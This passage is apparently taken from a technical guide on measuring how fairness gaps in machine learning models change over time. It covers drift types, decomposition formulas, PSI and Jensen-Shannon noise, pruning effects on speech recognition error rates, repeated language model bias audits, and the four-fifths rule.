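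Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) argue in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that this is common in medicine. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and doctors diagnose them when a measurement such as blood glucose exceeds a cut-off. Tests misclassify people near the cut-off more often, so sensitivity and specificity depend on how many people are there. When they simulated a population whose average moved towards the cut-off, prevalence and sensitivity rose while specificity fell. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30% over the full range of prevalence they simulated.

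In a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, one in three found a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of prevalence. If the same relation held over time, a 15-point rise in one group's prevalence would open a gap of 0.015 to 0.075 in false positive rates. These figures come from comparing studies of different populations, so they are only a rough guide to drift within one population.

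Parikh and colleagues suggest, as one example of prevalence drift, that a disease could become more prevalent in one group because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that fit the group better. The error rates would stay fixed only if the newly diagnosed patients resembled those diagnosed under the old criteria. If staff instead include more positive cases of the same kind when sampling an evaluation set, the error rates stay fixed almost by design.

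Prevalence can also rise because more people have the characteristics that put them at risk. This is covariate drift, and it affects a different set of metrics. Suppose a model's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of people with a score of 0.70 are positive. If P(Y | X) stays the same, the scores remain calibrated. But more people now have high scores, including some who are negative, so the false positive rate tends to rise.

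*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have calibrated scores and a common threshold of 0.50, but prevalences of 50% and 30%. The false positive rate is 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second, and the model misses 28.2% of positive cases in the first group and 52.6% in the second. If a single group's risk rose over time in the same way, its error rates could change similarly.

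*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses this effect to argue against inferring discrimination directly from error rates. A group can have a higher false positive rate because the decision-maker applies a lower threshold to it or because more of its members are at high risk. A new gap in false positive rates found during monitoring is ambiguous in the same way. Once outcomes are available, an analyst can check whether the scores are still calibrated. If they are but error rates have changed, a shift in risk is more plausible than pure prevalence drift.

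### A changing mix of cases

A group's accuracy is an average over different kinds of cases, so it can change even if the model's accuracy on each kind stays the same. Suppose a model is right about 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, whichever group they come from. If 80% of group A's cases and 48% of group D's are easy, their accuracies are 0.90 and 0.82, as in the first example. If D's share of easy cases then falls to 40%, its accuracy falls to 0.80 and the gap widens to 0.10.

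Covariate drift can change the mix in this way, while concept drift can change accuracy for cases of the same kind. A formula from economics and demography, the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, separates the two. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) presents it for differences in average outcomes between two populations. Applied to one group's accuracy at two dates, it becomes

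ΔM = Σ (new share − old share) × old accuracy + Σ new share × (new accuracy − old accuracy)

where the sums run over the kinds of cases. Suppose D's share of easy cases falls from 48% to 40% and its accuracy on hard cases falls from 0.70 to 0.65. Its overall accuracy drops from 0.82 to 0.77. The changed mix accounts for 0.020 of the drop and the lower accuracy on hard cases for 0.030. If A stays at 0.90, these are also the two parts of the increase in the gap. The split depends slightly on the order of calculation: if the analyst uses the new accuracies in the first sum and the old shares in the second, the parts are 0.024 and 0.026.

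Uniform concept drift can also widen the gap. If accuracy on hard cases falls to 0.65 in every group, overall accuracy drops by only 0.010 in A, where few cases are hard, but by 0.026 in D. The gap grows from 0.080 to 0.096, although the model has deteriorated equally across groups on each kind of case.

A real decline in accuracy can come from a change in the inputs (covariate shift) or in how the inputs relate to outcomes. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) examines a model based on demographic variables and diagnosis codes whose accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on a second population, mostly because of covariate shift. Another model's accuracy fell from 84% to 66% when it was moved from one US state to another, mainly because the same inputs went with different outcomes. In the medical data, nearly every variable's average had shifted significantly,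 so comparing averages did little to identify the cause. The paper compares whole populations, but an analyst could apply the same method to the groups with the highest and lowest scores.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes between groups. *FMMO* (2026), a study of drift monitoring, artificially shifted the age and race variables. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the false positive rate rose by 32.55% for the protected group and by 26% for the privileged group.

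A gap that comes entirely from the mix of cases may need a different response from one that remains within each kind of case. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, point out that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose data differ. They propose reweighting the whole population to match one group's mix, then comparing the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. In the example with easy and hard cases, reweighting the population to D's original mix gives an accuracy of 0.82, the same as D's, so the mix explains D's lower accuracy.

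The check requires an assumption about how the groups differ. For a model that doesn't use group membership, matching on inputs works if the groups differ only in their distribution of inputs, and matching on true outcomes works if they differ only in prevalence. If the relation between inputs and outcomes also differs, neither is enough in general. In US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that inputs explained more of the performance differences in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance coverage.

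Even a successful match doesn't show that the model is good enough. Hard cases may be hard because the training data contained few of them, and better data might help group D more than any other group. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their check can't distinguish a gap caused by a poorly fitted model from one caused by an unavoidable difference in difficulty.

Some shifts in inputs hardly affect fairness. In *DriftFair*, Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to identify the harmful ones by finding regions of the training data where accuracy is low and groups fare differently. They count drift as harmful if the share of new cases in these regions grows beyond a tolerance, or if the fairness metric deteriorates. A team can check the first condition before true outcomes arrive. But concept drift may create such regions where the training data showed none, and the team wouldn't notice them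 until it had the outcomes.

Retraining doesn't necessarily restore the original gap. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 loan applicants whose age and income were at first unrelated. Their model relied almost entirely on income, giving it a weight of 9.35 and age a weight of 0.01. They then made older applicants poorer on average and changed the true approval rule to count higher age against applicants. The original model lost both accuracy and demographic parity. A model retrained for accuracy gave age a weight of −3.45, so it penalized older applicants directly. They conclude that retraining for accuracy or fairness alone made the other worse.

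### Limits on how far the gap can move

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the largest disparity that could arise if each group's data change by no more than a given amount. This can help a team judge before deployment how much drift a model can tolerate. The model must stay fixed, and the team must set the drift limit for each group.

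Their result for covariate drift concerns selection rates. Let ω(x) be the frequency of an input x in a group after drift, divided by its frequency before. The group's new selection rate is the average of ω(x) times the model's decision over the old data. Since ω averages 1, the change in the selection rate is the covariance between ω and the decision. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the decision has a standard deviation of at most √(β(1 − β)), where β is the old selection rate. For two groups g and h, the new gap is therefore at most

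G + √(β_g(1 − β_g)V_g) + √(β_h(1 − β_h)V_h)

where V is the variance of ω in each group.

Suppose 80% of group g's applicants are of type 1 and 20% are of type 2, then the shares change to 60% and 40%. The values of ω are 0.75 and 2, and their standard deviation is 0.50. If the old selection rate was 0.20 and group h doesn't change, the gap can grow by at most 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. A model that selects everyone of type 2 and no one of type 1 can reach this limit, since its selection rate doubles to 0.40. But if the model selects a fifth of each type, the same drift has no effect. The bound gives only the worst case. Once the new inputs are available, a team can calculate the new selection rates directly instead.

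For prevalence drift, the limit follows from the selection-rate formula. If prevalence changes by at most B_g and B_h in the two groups, the new selection gap is at most

G + B_g × |TPR_g − FPR_g| + B_h × |TPR_h − FPR_h|

With the earlier TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.10, and a limit of 0.15 on each group's change in prevalence, the gap can grow by up to 0.21. This happens if the groups start with equal selection rates and prevalence rises by 0.15 in one and falls by 0.15 in the other. If prevalence rises by 0.15 in both, the gap doesn't change. Chen and colleagues explain that the bound overestimates disparities when selection rates move together because it ignores the direction of each change. They also note that the bound is looser for more accurate classifiers, because TPR − FPR is larger.

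With more than two groups, Chen and colleagues add up the differences between all pairs, so their measure no longer equals the max-min gap. A limit on the max-min gap is also easy to derive. If each group g's selection rate moves by at most c_g, the new gap is at most the old gap plus the two largest values of c_g, because the new gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest new rates.

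Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million census records from all 50 US states. They trained classifiers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and measured the selection gap between women and men. Between 2014 and 2018, the change in a typical state's data looked more like prevalence drift than covariate drift. The prevalence bound overestimated the change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. Covariate drift better described moving a model from one state to another, and there the bound on the selection gap was useful only for some decision thresholds.

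These results support using the bounds as a rough stress test but not as guarantees, because the census data only approximately satisfied the assumptions. Chen and colleagues add that their bounds for the two kinds of drift can't simply be combined when both occur. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) criticizes methods in this field more broadly, because they tend to depend on a particular type of shift or require knowledge of the deployment data during training. It proposes training classifiers to remain stable when the composition of groups changes, which doesn't address every form of drift.

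### False drift from changing sample sizes

The measured gap can widen just because samples shrink, even if only one small group's sample does. If that group's sample falls from 200 cases per period to 50, the standard error of its measured accuracy doubles, from 0.028 to 0.057 at a true accuracy of 0.80.

Suppose four groups have the same true accuracy. Three have samples of 2,000 cases each, while the fourth group's sample falls below its original 200. The average measured gap then grows from about 0.03 to 0.05. It narrows again if the fourth group's sample returns to 200, even though neither the model nor the people it serves have changed at any point.

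Shrinking a group's sample raises the average gap less when the true gap is wide. With the original accuracies of 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.82, and 2,000 cases in each group except D, reducing D's sample from 200 to 50 raises the average gap only from 0.081 to 0.087. But the standard error of D's accuracy grows from 0.027 to 0.054, so a single month's gap could easily be five percentage points too high or too low.

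A real change in prevalence can make another metric appear to drift. If a group has 1,000 cases in each period and its prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the number of positive cases falls from 200 to 50. The standard error of the group's true positive rate then doubles, even if the rate itself stays the same. As a result, the measured gap in true positive rates tends to widen, although Asiaee and Aryan prove that the underlying gap is one of those that prevalence drift does not affect.

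Delayed outcomes can make the gap look widest in the most recent months. A lender may know the outcomes of 200 loans from last year but only 50 from last month. The gap for the latest month will tend to be too wide at first and then shrink as more outcomes arrive. If a chart shows first estimates for recent months and completed figures for older ones, the gap can seem to have widened recently every time the chart is updated.

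A minimum sample size can replace this gradual distortion with sudden jumps. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), which describes a monitoring system, applies a minimum of 500 cases per group to the Adult income data. This removes two racial groups, with 311 and 271 members, and reduces the gap in selection rates from 0.330 to 0.288 without any change to the model. A group whose size fluctuates around the minimum would repeatedly enter and leave the calculation.

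Tests for drift in the inputs can also mislead when samples are small. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods and found that the population stability index, a common measure of change in a distribution, gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 cases per batch. If a group's sample falls to 50, an alarm about its inputs and a wider performance gap may therefore appear together only because the sample is small.

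When a group shrinks from 200 cases to 50 and the gap widens, an analyst can check the effect of sample size by drawing many random samples of 50 from the group's earlier 200 cases and recalculating the earlier gap each time. If those gaps are typically as wide as the new one, the smaller sample is enough to explain the increase.

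## Comparing how far each group has shifted

The max-min gap can stay the same while drift helps some groups and harms others, so an analyst may also want to measure the gap in shifts, which is the highest shift of any group minus the lowest. Each shift can be a signed change in the group's performance or an unsigned distance between its old and new data.

### How the gap in shifts limits the change in the gap

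Write Δᵢ = M′ᵢ − Mᵢ for the change in group i's value between the two dates. The gap in signed shifts is

S = max Δ − min Δ

In the earlier example where groups A and D trade places, the max-min gap is 0.08 at both dates, but S is 0.08 − (−0.08) = 0.16.

The gap can never change by more than S. Each new value is the old value plus the change, so the highest new value is at most max M + max Δ, and the lowest is at least min M + min Δ. Subtracting the lowest from the highest gives G′ ≤ G + S. The same argument works backwards, because each old value is the new value minus the change, and reversing the signs of the changes doesn't alter their range. This gives G ≤ G′ + S, and together

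|G′ − G| ≤ S

This is the triangle inequality for the range, by which the range of a sum is at most the sum of the ranges. Applied to the changes, it also gives an upper limit, S ≤ G + G′. The groups that trade places reach this limit, since 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16.

S is also the largest change in the difference between any two groups. If S is 0.01, no group has gained or lost more than one percentage point relative to any other. The max-min gap can stay stable even when groups shift by more than that relative to each other.

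With two groups, S is the size of the change in the signed difference between them, which economists call a difference in differences. If the same group stays ahead, S equals the size of the change in the gap, so it adds information only when the groups swap order or there are more than two.

S doesn't show whether a change was for the better, so a reader also needs the individual shifts to interpret it. If D's accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.90 and the other groups stay at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.87, S is 0.08 and the gap narrows to 0.03. If A's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.98 instead, S is again 0.08, but the gap widens to 0.16. The max-min gap is therefore better for measuring how unequal a model is now, while S is better for checking whether an event such as a model update or a recession affected groups differently.

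Noise inflates S more than it inflates the gap. If the samples at the two dates are independent, errors from both contribute to each group's change, so the standard error of the change is √2 times that of the group's accuracy at one date. For ten groups of 500 people with a constant true accuracy of 0.8, the average S in a sample is 0.078, compared with 0.055 for the gap. Large differences between the groups' accuracy levels reduce the inflation of the gap but not of S, because S depends only on the changes. Testing the same cases at both dates reduces the inflation of S, since part of the error cancels.

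### Judging a model update by its shifts

Researchers who study pruning, which removes parts of a neural network so that it needs less computation to run, often judge fairness by how far each group's performance shifts. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) measures the signed change in each group's loss, a measure of prediction error, and defines unfairness as the largest difference in this change between groups. *Balancing Act* (2023) argues that accuracy should change about equally across groups. It doesn't try to make the pruned model equally accurate for every group, because the original model may already perform better for some than others.

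This standard separates the effect of pruning from earlier disparities, but it also allows those disparities to remain. A model passes perfectly if its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.85 in one group and from 0.60 to 0.55 in another, while an update that raises only the second group's accuracy, from 0.60 to 0.70, fails.

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, report both levels and shifts. They removed layers from the part of a speech recognition system that processes audio, retrained the component connecting it to a language model, and tested each version on the same 26,417 recordings. The table shows word error rates, in per cent, for their largest model:

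| Group | No layers removed | Two removed | Eight removed | Change after eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7 | 13.1 | 26.5 | +12.8 |
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4 | 13.7 | 31.4 | +18.0 |
| Hispanic | 20.0 | 19.2 | 33.9 | +13.9 |
| White | 20.6 | 20.1 | 31.7 | +11.1 |
| Native American | 21.5 | 19.0 | 33.5 | +12.0 |
| Middle Eastern and North African | 23.0 | 22.3 | 37.3 | +14.3 |
| Black | 27.2 | 28.1 | 51.0 | +23.8 |
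| Max-min gap | 13.8 | 15.0 | 24.5 | |

Removing eight layers widened the max-min gap by 10.7 points and produced a gap in shifts of 12.7. Removing two layers widened the max-min gap by only 1.2 points, but the gap in shifts was 3.4, because the error rate fell by 2.5 points for Native American speakers and rose by 0.9 for Black speakers. Native American speakers were in the middle of the ranking, so their improvement didn't affect the max-min gap. The overall error rate fell from 21.6% to 21.1%, so a team that looked only at this figure would have missed the harm to Black speakers.

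The results also depend on whether the analyst subtracts or divides error rates. Removing eight layers raised the error rate by the most percentage points for Black speakers, but it multiplied the rate by 2.34 for Native Hawaiian speakers and by 1.87 for Black speakers. In a second set of English recordings, grouped by accent, the gap and the gap in shifts both show a widening of 2.3 points, but the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest fell slightly, from 1.42 to 1.39. Kolluri and colleagues use the ratio to conclude that pruning didn't clearly amplify the disparity in those recordings.

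The gap between age groups narrowed because error rates rose more slowly for the oldest speakers, who started with the highest rate, than for the other groups. A list of signed shifts makes this levelling down obvious because it shows every group's error rate rising. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the small differences after the first pruning step could be due to chance in the retraining.

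### Repeating an audit of a language model

The gap in shifts is also useful when a company relies on a language model that its provider can change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. One of them, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier a year later, so Facchini repeated the audit with identical prompts in September 2026 and again five weeks after that. Each run had 5,400 calls. The table shows how much more the model invested in each group than in White American founders, in standard deviations:

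| Origin suggested by the name | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| White American | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-min gap | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Over the year, the max-min gap fell by only 0.08, but the groups' shifts differed by as much as 0.30 because the advantage for French names disappeared. Using White American founders as the reference affects neither number, since it subtracts the same amount from every group and that amount cancels when groups are compared.

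The repeat after five weeks gives a rough estimate of the noise. Facchini detected no change between those two runs, yet the gap in shifts was 0.16, about half the figure for the whole year. Each origin also had only six names. When Facchini allowed for the variation between names and for multiple tests, no single group's change was significant. Facchini did detect a change when testing all nine effects of gender, origin and university jointly (p = 0.005), so the model's overall pattern probably changed, but the evidence about any particular group is weak.

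Using identical prompts at each date matters for such comparisons. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, ran two bias tests on 13 language models with 22 prompt formats that differed only in details such as how they labelled the answer choices. The format typically accounted for 55% to 90% of the variance, depending on the score. One model's bias score on questions about physical appearance ranged from −0.002 to 0.122 across formats, where zero is unbiased. An auditor who changed the format between two dates could therefore record a large shift in a model that hadn't changed.

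Tang and colleagues propose comparing shifts within a conversation instead of scores on a test. Two copies of the same model discuss a question, and the researchers tell one that it is, for example, a Black physician. When the copies disagree, the researchers record how often each one switches to the other's answer in the next round. They use differences in differences to check whether this rate depends on the assigned identity. Across 8 million transcripts, each model showed a characteristic pattern that recurred on different sets of questions. The method measures shifts between rounds of one conversation, not changes in a model over months. An auditor could repeat the experiment later and compare the patterns.

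### Distances between old and new data

Distances can be computed without true outcomes, unlike signed changes in accuracy. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that before a bank learns which of its current customers default, it can check whether they resemble the customers on whom it developed its model.

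The usual measure in banking is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a variable, such as income or predicted risk, into B bins. If qⱼ is the share of a group's cases in bin j at the old date and pⱼ is the share at the new date, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the index is zero only if each bin's share is the same at both dates. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial change. If a bin is empty at one date but not the other, the index is infinite.

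The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2:

distance = √(½ Σ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ/mⱼ))

The quantity under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains it by imagining that someone draws a case from the old or new data with equal probability. The divergence is how much knowing the case's bin reduces uncertainty, in bits, about which data it came from. Both the divergence and its square root, the distance, are 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Software that uses natural logarithms gives a maximum distance of 0.83 instead, so thresholds for the two versions aren't interchangeable.

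Neither PSI nor Jensen-Shannon distance has a sign, so two groups can shift in opposite directions and get the same value. Suppose half the cases in each of two groups are easy, and the model is right about 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. The share of easy cases then rises to 60% in one group and falls to 40% in the other. Both groups have a PSI of 0.041 and a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.085, so the gap in distances is zero. But accuracy rises from 0.825 to 0.85 in the first group and falls from 0.825 to 0.80 in the second, so the max-min gap grows from 0 to 0.05. The inequality |G′ − G| ≤ S therefore holds only for signed shifts in the base metric, and a gap in distances does not limit how much the max-min gap can change.

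A large distance may also come with little change in performance. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks the credit records of the whole population for marketing purposes. Every customer's record now shows an additional enquiry, which a model may treat as a sign of risk, although nobody has become more likely to default. A distance would measure the change but not identify its cause. Distances are useful for finding groups whose data need investigation, but not for estimating how much better or worse the model performs for them.

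### Why small groups seem to shift more

The signed shift of a small group is noisy, but the errors average out over many periods. A distance can't be negative, and every chance difference between the samples increases it, so averaging doesn't remove its errors.

The size of this bias for the PSI follows from a short calculation. Suppose the true share in bin j is πⱼ at both dates and the samples have n and n′ cases. For small differences, ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) is approximately (pⱼ − qⱼ)/πⱼ, so the index is approximately Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²/πⱼ. The average of (pⱼ − qⱼ)² is πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)(1/n + 1/n′). Dividing by πⱼ and adding up the B bins gives

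expected PSI with no change ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/n′)

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the full distribution. Without a real change, the PSI follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/n′). The Jensen-Shannon divergence in natural logarithms is about one-eighth of the PSI. Dividing it by ln 2 and taking the square root gives the distance on the scale from 0 to 1. For ten bins and no real change, the results are:

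| Cases at each date | Average PSI | PSI exceeded in 5% of samples | Average Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.025 |

These approximations are good enough for monitoring. With 200 cases in ten equally likely bins, the true average PSI is about 3% higher than the formula gives. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated 10,000 pairs of samples and found an average PSI of 0.0183, against a predicted 0.0180. They report a sample size of 500, but the formula gives 0.036 for that size, and both of their figures fit a sample size of 1,000. They recommend at least 400 cases at each date for tests based on the chi-square distribution, and at least five expected cases in every bin.

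With 200 cases at each date, a variable that hasn't changed has a 35% chance of exceeding the PSI threshold of 0.1 and a 78% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.1 for the Jensen-Shannon distance. If one group has 5,000 cases at each date and another has 200, noise alone produces an average gap of about 0.09 in the PSI and 0.10 in the distance, so the smaller group will almost always seem to have drifted more.

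The bias persists when the groups really have shifted. If the true Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.10 in both groups, the measured distance will average about 0.10 in the group of 5,000 and 0.16 in the group of 200. An organisation that retrained its model whenever one group seemed to drift more than the others would often be reacting to group size.

An analyst can remove most of the bias by subtracting the expected noise from each group's PSI or divergence before comparing groups. Drawing samples of equal size from every group instead makes the bias similar across groups but discards data. Using fewer bins also reduces noise but can hide real changes within a bin. To test whether a single group has changed, du Pisanie and colleagues simulate samples from the old distribution and compare the observed index with the simulated ones. Their method treats the old shares as known exactly. If the old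 sample is as small as the new one, this ignores half the noise, so shuffling the cases between the two dates is safer.

In very large samples, such a test detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers at each date, in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%, although the PSI is only 0.0001. A monitoring team therefore needs to consider both the size of a shift and the evidence that it is real.

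### Does unequal drift predict unfairness?

In *Is it Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model becomes less fair when one group's data change more than other groups' data. They used five data sets. Two cover 1,427 and 1,246 students who took courses at an Australian university from 2015 to 2020. The others are synthetic bank-fraud data with 319,672 cases, the Adult income data, and criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The last two have no dates, so the researchers created artificial drift in the most important variables.

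Researchers compared four ordinary types of model with 22 versions that used one of seven fairness algorithms. For each of two groups, such as students with different citizenship, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between the training data and data from two later periods. They treated a distance of 0.1 or more as significant, a threshold from the monitoring company Evidently AI, but noted that no accepted standard exists. They then averaged the difference between the groups' distances over the six most important variables. They call this average gap differential covariate drift.

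In the larger student data set, the gap in drift for one of the models rose from 0.15 in the years just before the COVID-19 pandemic to 0.20 in 2020, while the gap in equalized odds fell from 0.07 to 0.05. The difference in error rates changed sign, from −0.06 to 0.07, although the same group had drifted more in both periods. Deho and colleagues conclude that neither the size nor the direction of unequal drift determines the size or direction of unfairness.

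A single counterexample refutes the claim that more unequal drift always makes a model less fair, and the example of easy and hard cases shows why the claim should fail. But it doesn't show that unequal drift and unfairness are unrelated. Deho and colleagues found high unfairness in the student data, where important variables drifted unequally, and low unfairness in the bank data, where the gap in drift was at most about 0.03. They say that significant and unequal drift in important variables is likely to increase unfairness, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that there is no correlation.

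The numbers from the student data are also uncertain. If the 1,427 students were spread evenly over two groups and three periods, each group would have about 240 students per period. With ten bins, noise alone would produce an average distance of 0.11, which is above the threshold for significant drift. If one group is much smaller than the other, noise also creates a gap between their distances. This gap would tend to be wider in 2020, because a single year contains fewer students than the several years before it.

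The fall in the equalized odds gap from 0.07 to 0.05 could be noise too. A true positive rate of 0.8 based on 100 students has a standard error of 0.04. Deho and colleagues averaged their results over 200 resamples of the training data, but this doesn't reduce the error from having few students in the test data. A comparison of two groups also can't show what happens when several groups drift and different groups become the highest and lowest.

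### Comparing groups with each other

*FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) describes a monitoring system that compares the groups' predictions with each other at each date, rather than with the training data. Its measure, Quantile Demographic Disparity (QDD), doesn't need true outcomes. In this it is like a distance, but it also has a sign.

To calculate it, the system sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest and divides them into the same number of equal bins. With ten bins, the first contains the lowest tenth of each group's scores. For bin b,

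QDD_b = (mean score of group 1 in bin b) − (mean score of group 2 in bin b)

QDD has the same units as the prediction, such as dollars. If all predicted salaries doubled, QDD would double, but with the bins rescaled to match, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two groups would stay the same. With more than two groups, the largest pairwise QDD in a bin is the max-min gap in the groups' mean scores.

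Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the system on a model that predicts salaries for 20,000 simulated job seekers a day. On the second day, a software error records all women with postgraduate degrees as having a first degree, which lowers their predicted salaries by $20,000. With a single bin, the QDD between women and men goes from $156 to −$8,677, and the system traces most of the change to the education variable. The QDD moves in the right direction, but the size of the change is puzzling, because the error should lower women's average by only about $4,000 if a fifth of job seekers have postgraduate degrees, as the paper states.

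They also tested measures that require a cut-off, such as the difference between the shares of women and men with predicted salaries above $100,000. That difference was 0.083 on the second day, too small to trigger an alarm set at 0.20. The ratio of the shares fell below the usual limit of 0.8 only with a cut-off of $200,000. QDD needs no cut-off, but the analyst still has to choose the number of bins. With one bin, a disadvantage for women at high salaries could cancel an advantage at low ones. If a group is small, using many bins leaves few people in each.

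QDD measures a disparity at one date, so it stays the same if every group's predictions rise equally, and it can be large even when nothing has drifted. Ghosh and colleagues suggest subtracting the QDD in the training data from the current QDD. For two groups, this is the difference between their signed shifts in each bin, and its absolute value is the gap in shifts. A bank can use this difference to see that predictions for one group have fallen relative to another's long before any loans default. But without outcomes, the bank can't tell whether the model has become less accurate for that group or has correctly detected a change in risk. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend using QDD with measures based on true outcomes.

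## Other ways to summarize disparity

The max-min gap is one of many ways to turn a list of group results into a single number. Some alternatives take the ratio of the highest and lowest results instead of the difference, some use every group instead of just two, and some give large groups more weight. The choice of measure can change which of two models appears fairer, and whether a disparity appears to have grown since last year.

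### One set of error rates

Suppose a model's error rates in four groups are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.12. The table shows nine summaries of these rates, before and after each of three changes: every rate halves, every rate rises by 0.05, or the best group's rate falls to zero while the others stay the same.

| Summary | Original rates | All halved | All 0.05 higher | Best group at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
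| Max-min gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Highest over lowest | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 | infinite |
| Highest over geometric mean | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | infinite |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.035 | 0.0175 | 0.035 | 0.0375 |
| Variance | 0.0022 | 0.00055 | 0.0022 | 0.0027 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Generalized entropy index | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Average of the others minus the best | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
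| Worst group's rate | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four rates, or 0.038. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the rates from their ordinary mean, which is 0.05. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is the average difference between two groups' rates divided by twice the mean. The table's version of the generalized entropy index is half the average squared distance from the mean, divided by the square of the mean. US health statisticians compare the best group with the average of the others.

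Halving every group's error rate also halves the summaries based on subtraction (the variance falls to a quarter) but does not change those based on division. If every rate instead rises by 0.05, the summaries based on subtraction stay the same and those based on division fall. So whether drift common to all groups changes the measured disparity depends on whether it adds to the error rates or multiplies them. A fault that spoils 5% of cases in every group adds nearly the same amount to each error rate, which leaves the gap almost unchanged but cuts the ratio from 6 to 2.4. If blurrier photographs double every group's error rate, the gap doubles and the ratio stays at 6.

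The gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. If the best group's error rate falls from 0.02 to 0.008 and the worst group's from 0.12 to 0.06, the gap narrows from 0.10 to 0.052, but the ratio rises from 6 to 7.5. This happens because the worst group's error rate falls by more percentage points but by a smaller proportion.

Relative summaries, such as ratios and the Gini coefficient, also depend on whether the analyst uses error rates or accuracies. The same four groups have accuracies of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.88. The lowest accuracy is 90% of the highest, which looks nearly equal, but the worst group's error rate is six times the best group's. The Gini coefficient is 0.50 for the error rates and 0.03 for the accuracies. The max-min gap, the mean absolute deviation and the variance are the same for both.

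### Ratios and the four-fifths rule

The best-known ratio is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the rule, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. New York City's impact ratios use the same calculation.

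The four-fifths rule allows larger gaps between groups when selection rates are higher. Selection rates of 0.60 and 0.50 differ by ten percentage points but pass, because their ratio is 0.83. Rates of 0.10 and 0.07 differ by only three points but fail, because their ratio is 0.70. A tool that selects 98% of one group and 88% of another also passes, even though it rejects the second group at six times the rate of the first.

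Chance alone often produces a ratio below four-fifths in small samples. If a tool's true selection rate is 20% in every group, and each group has 100 applicants, the lower of two groups' observed rates is below four-fifths of the higher about 42% of the time. With five such groups, the lowest rate is below four-fifths of the highest more than 90% of the time. Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not be adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a ratio above four-fifths may be adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

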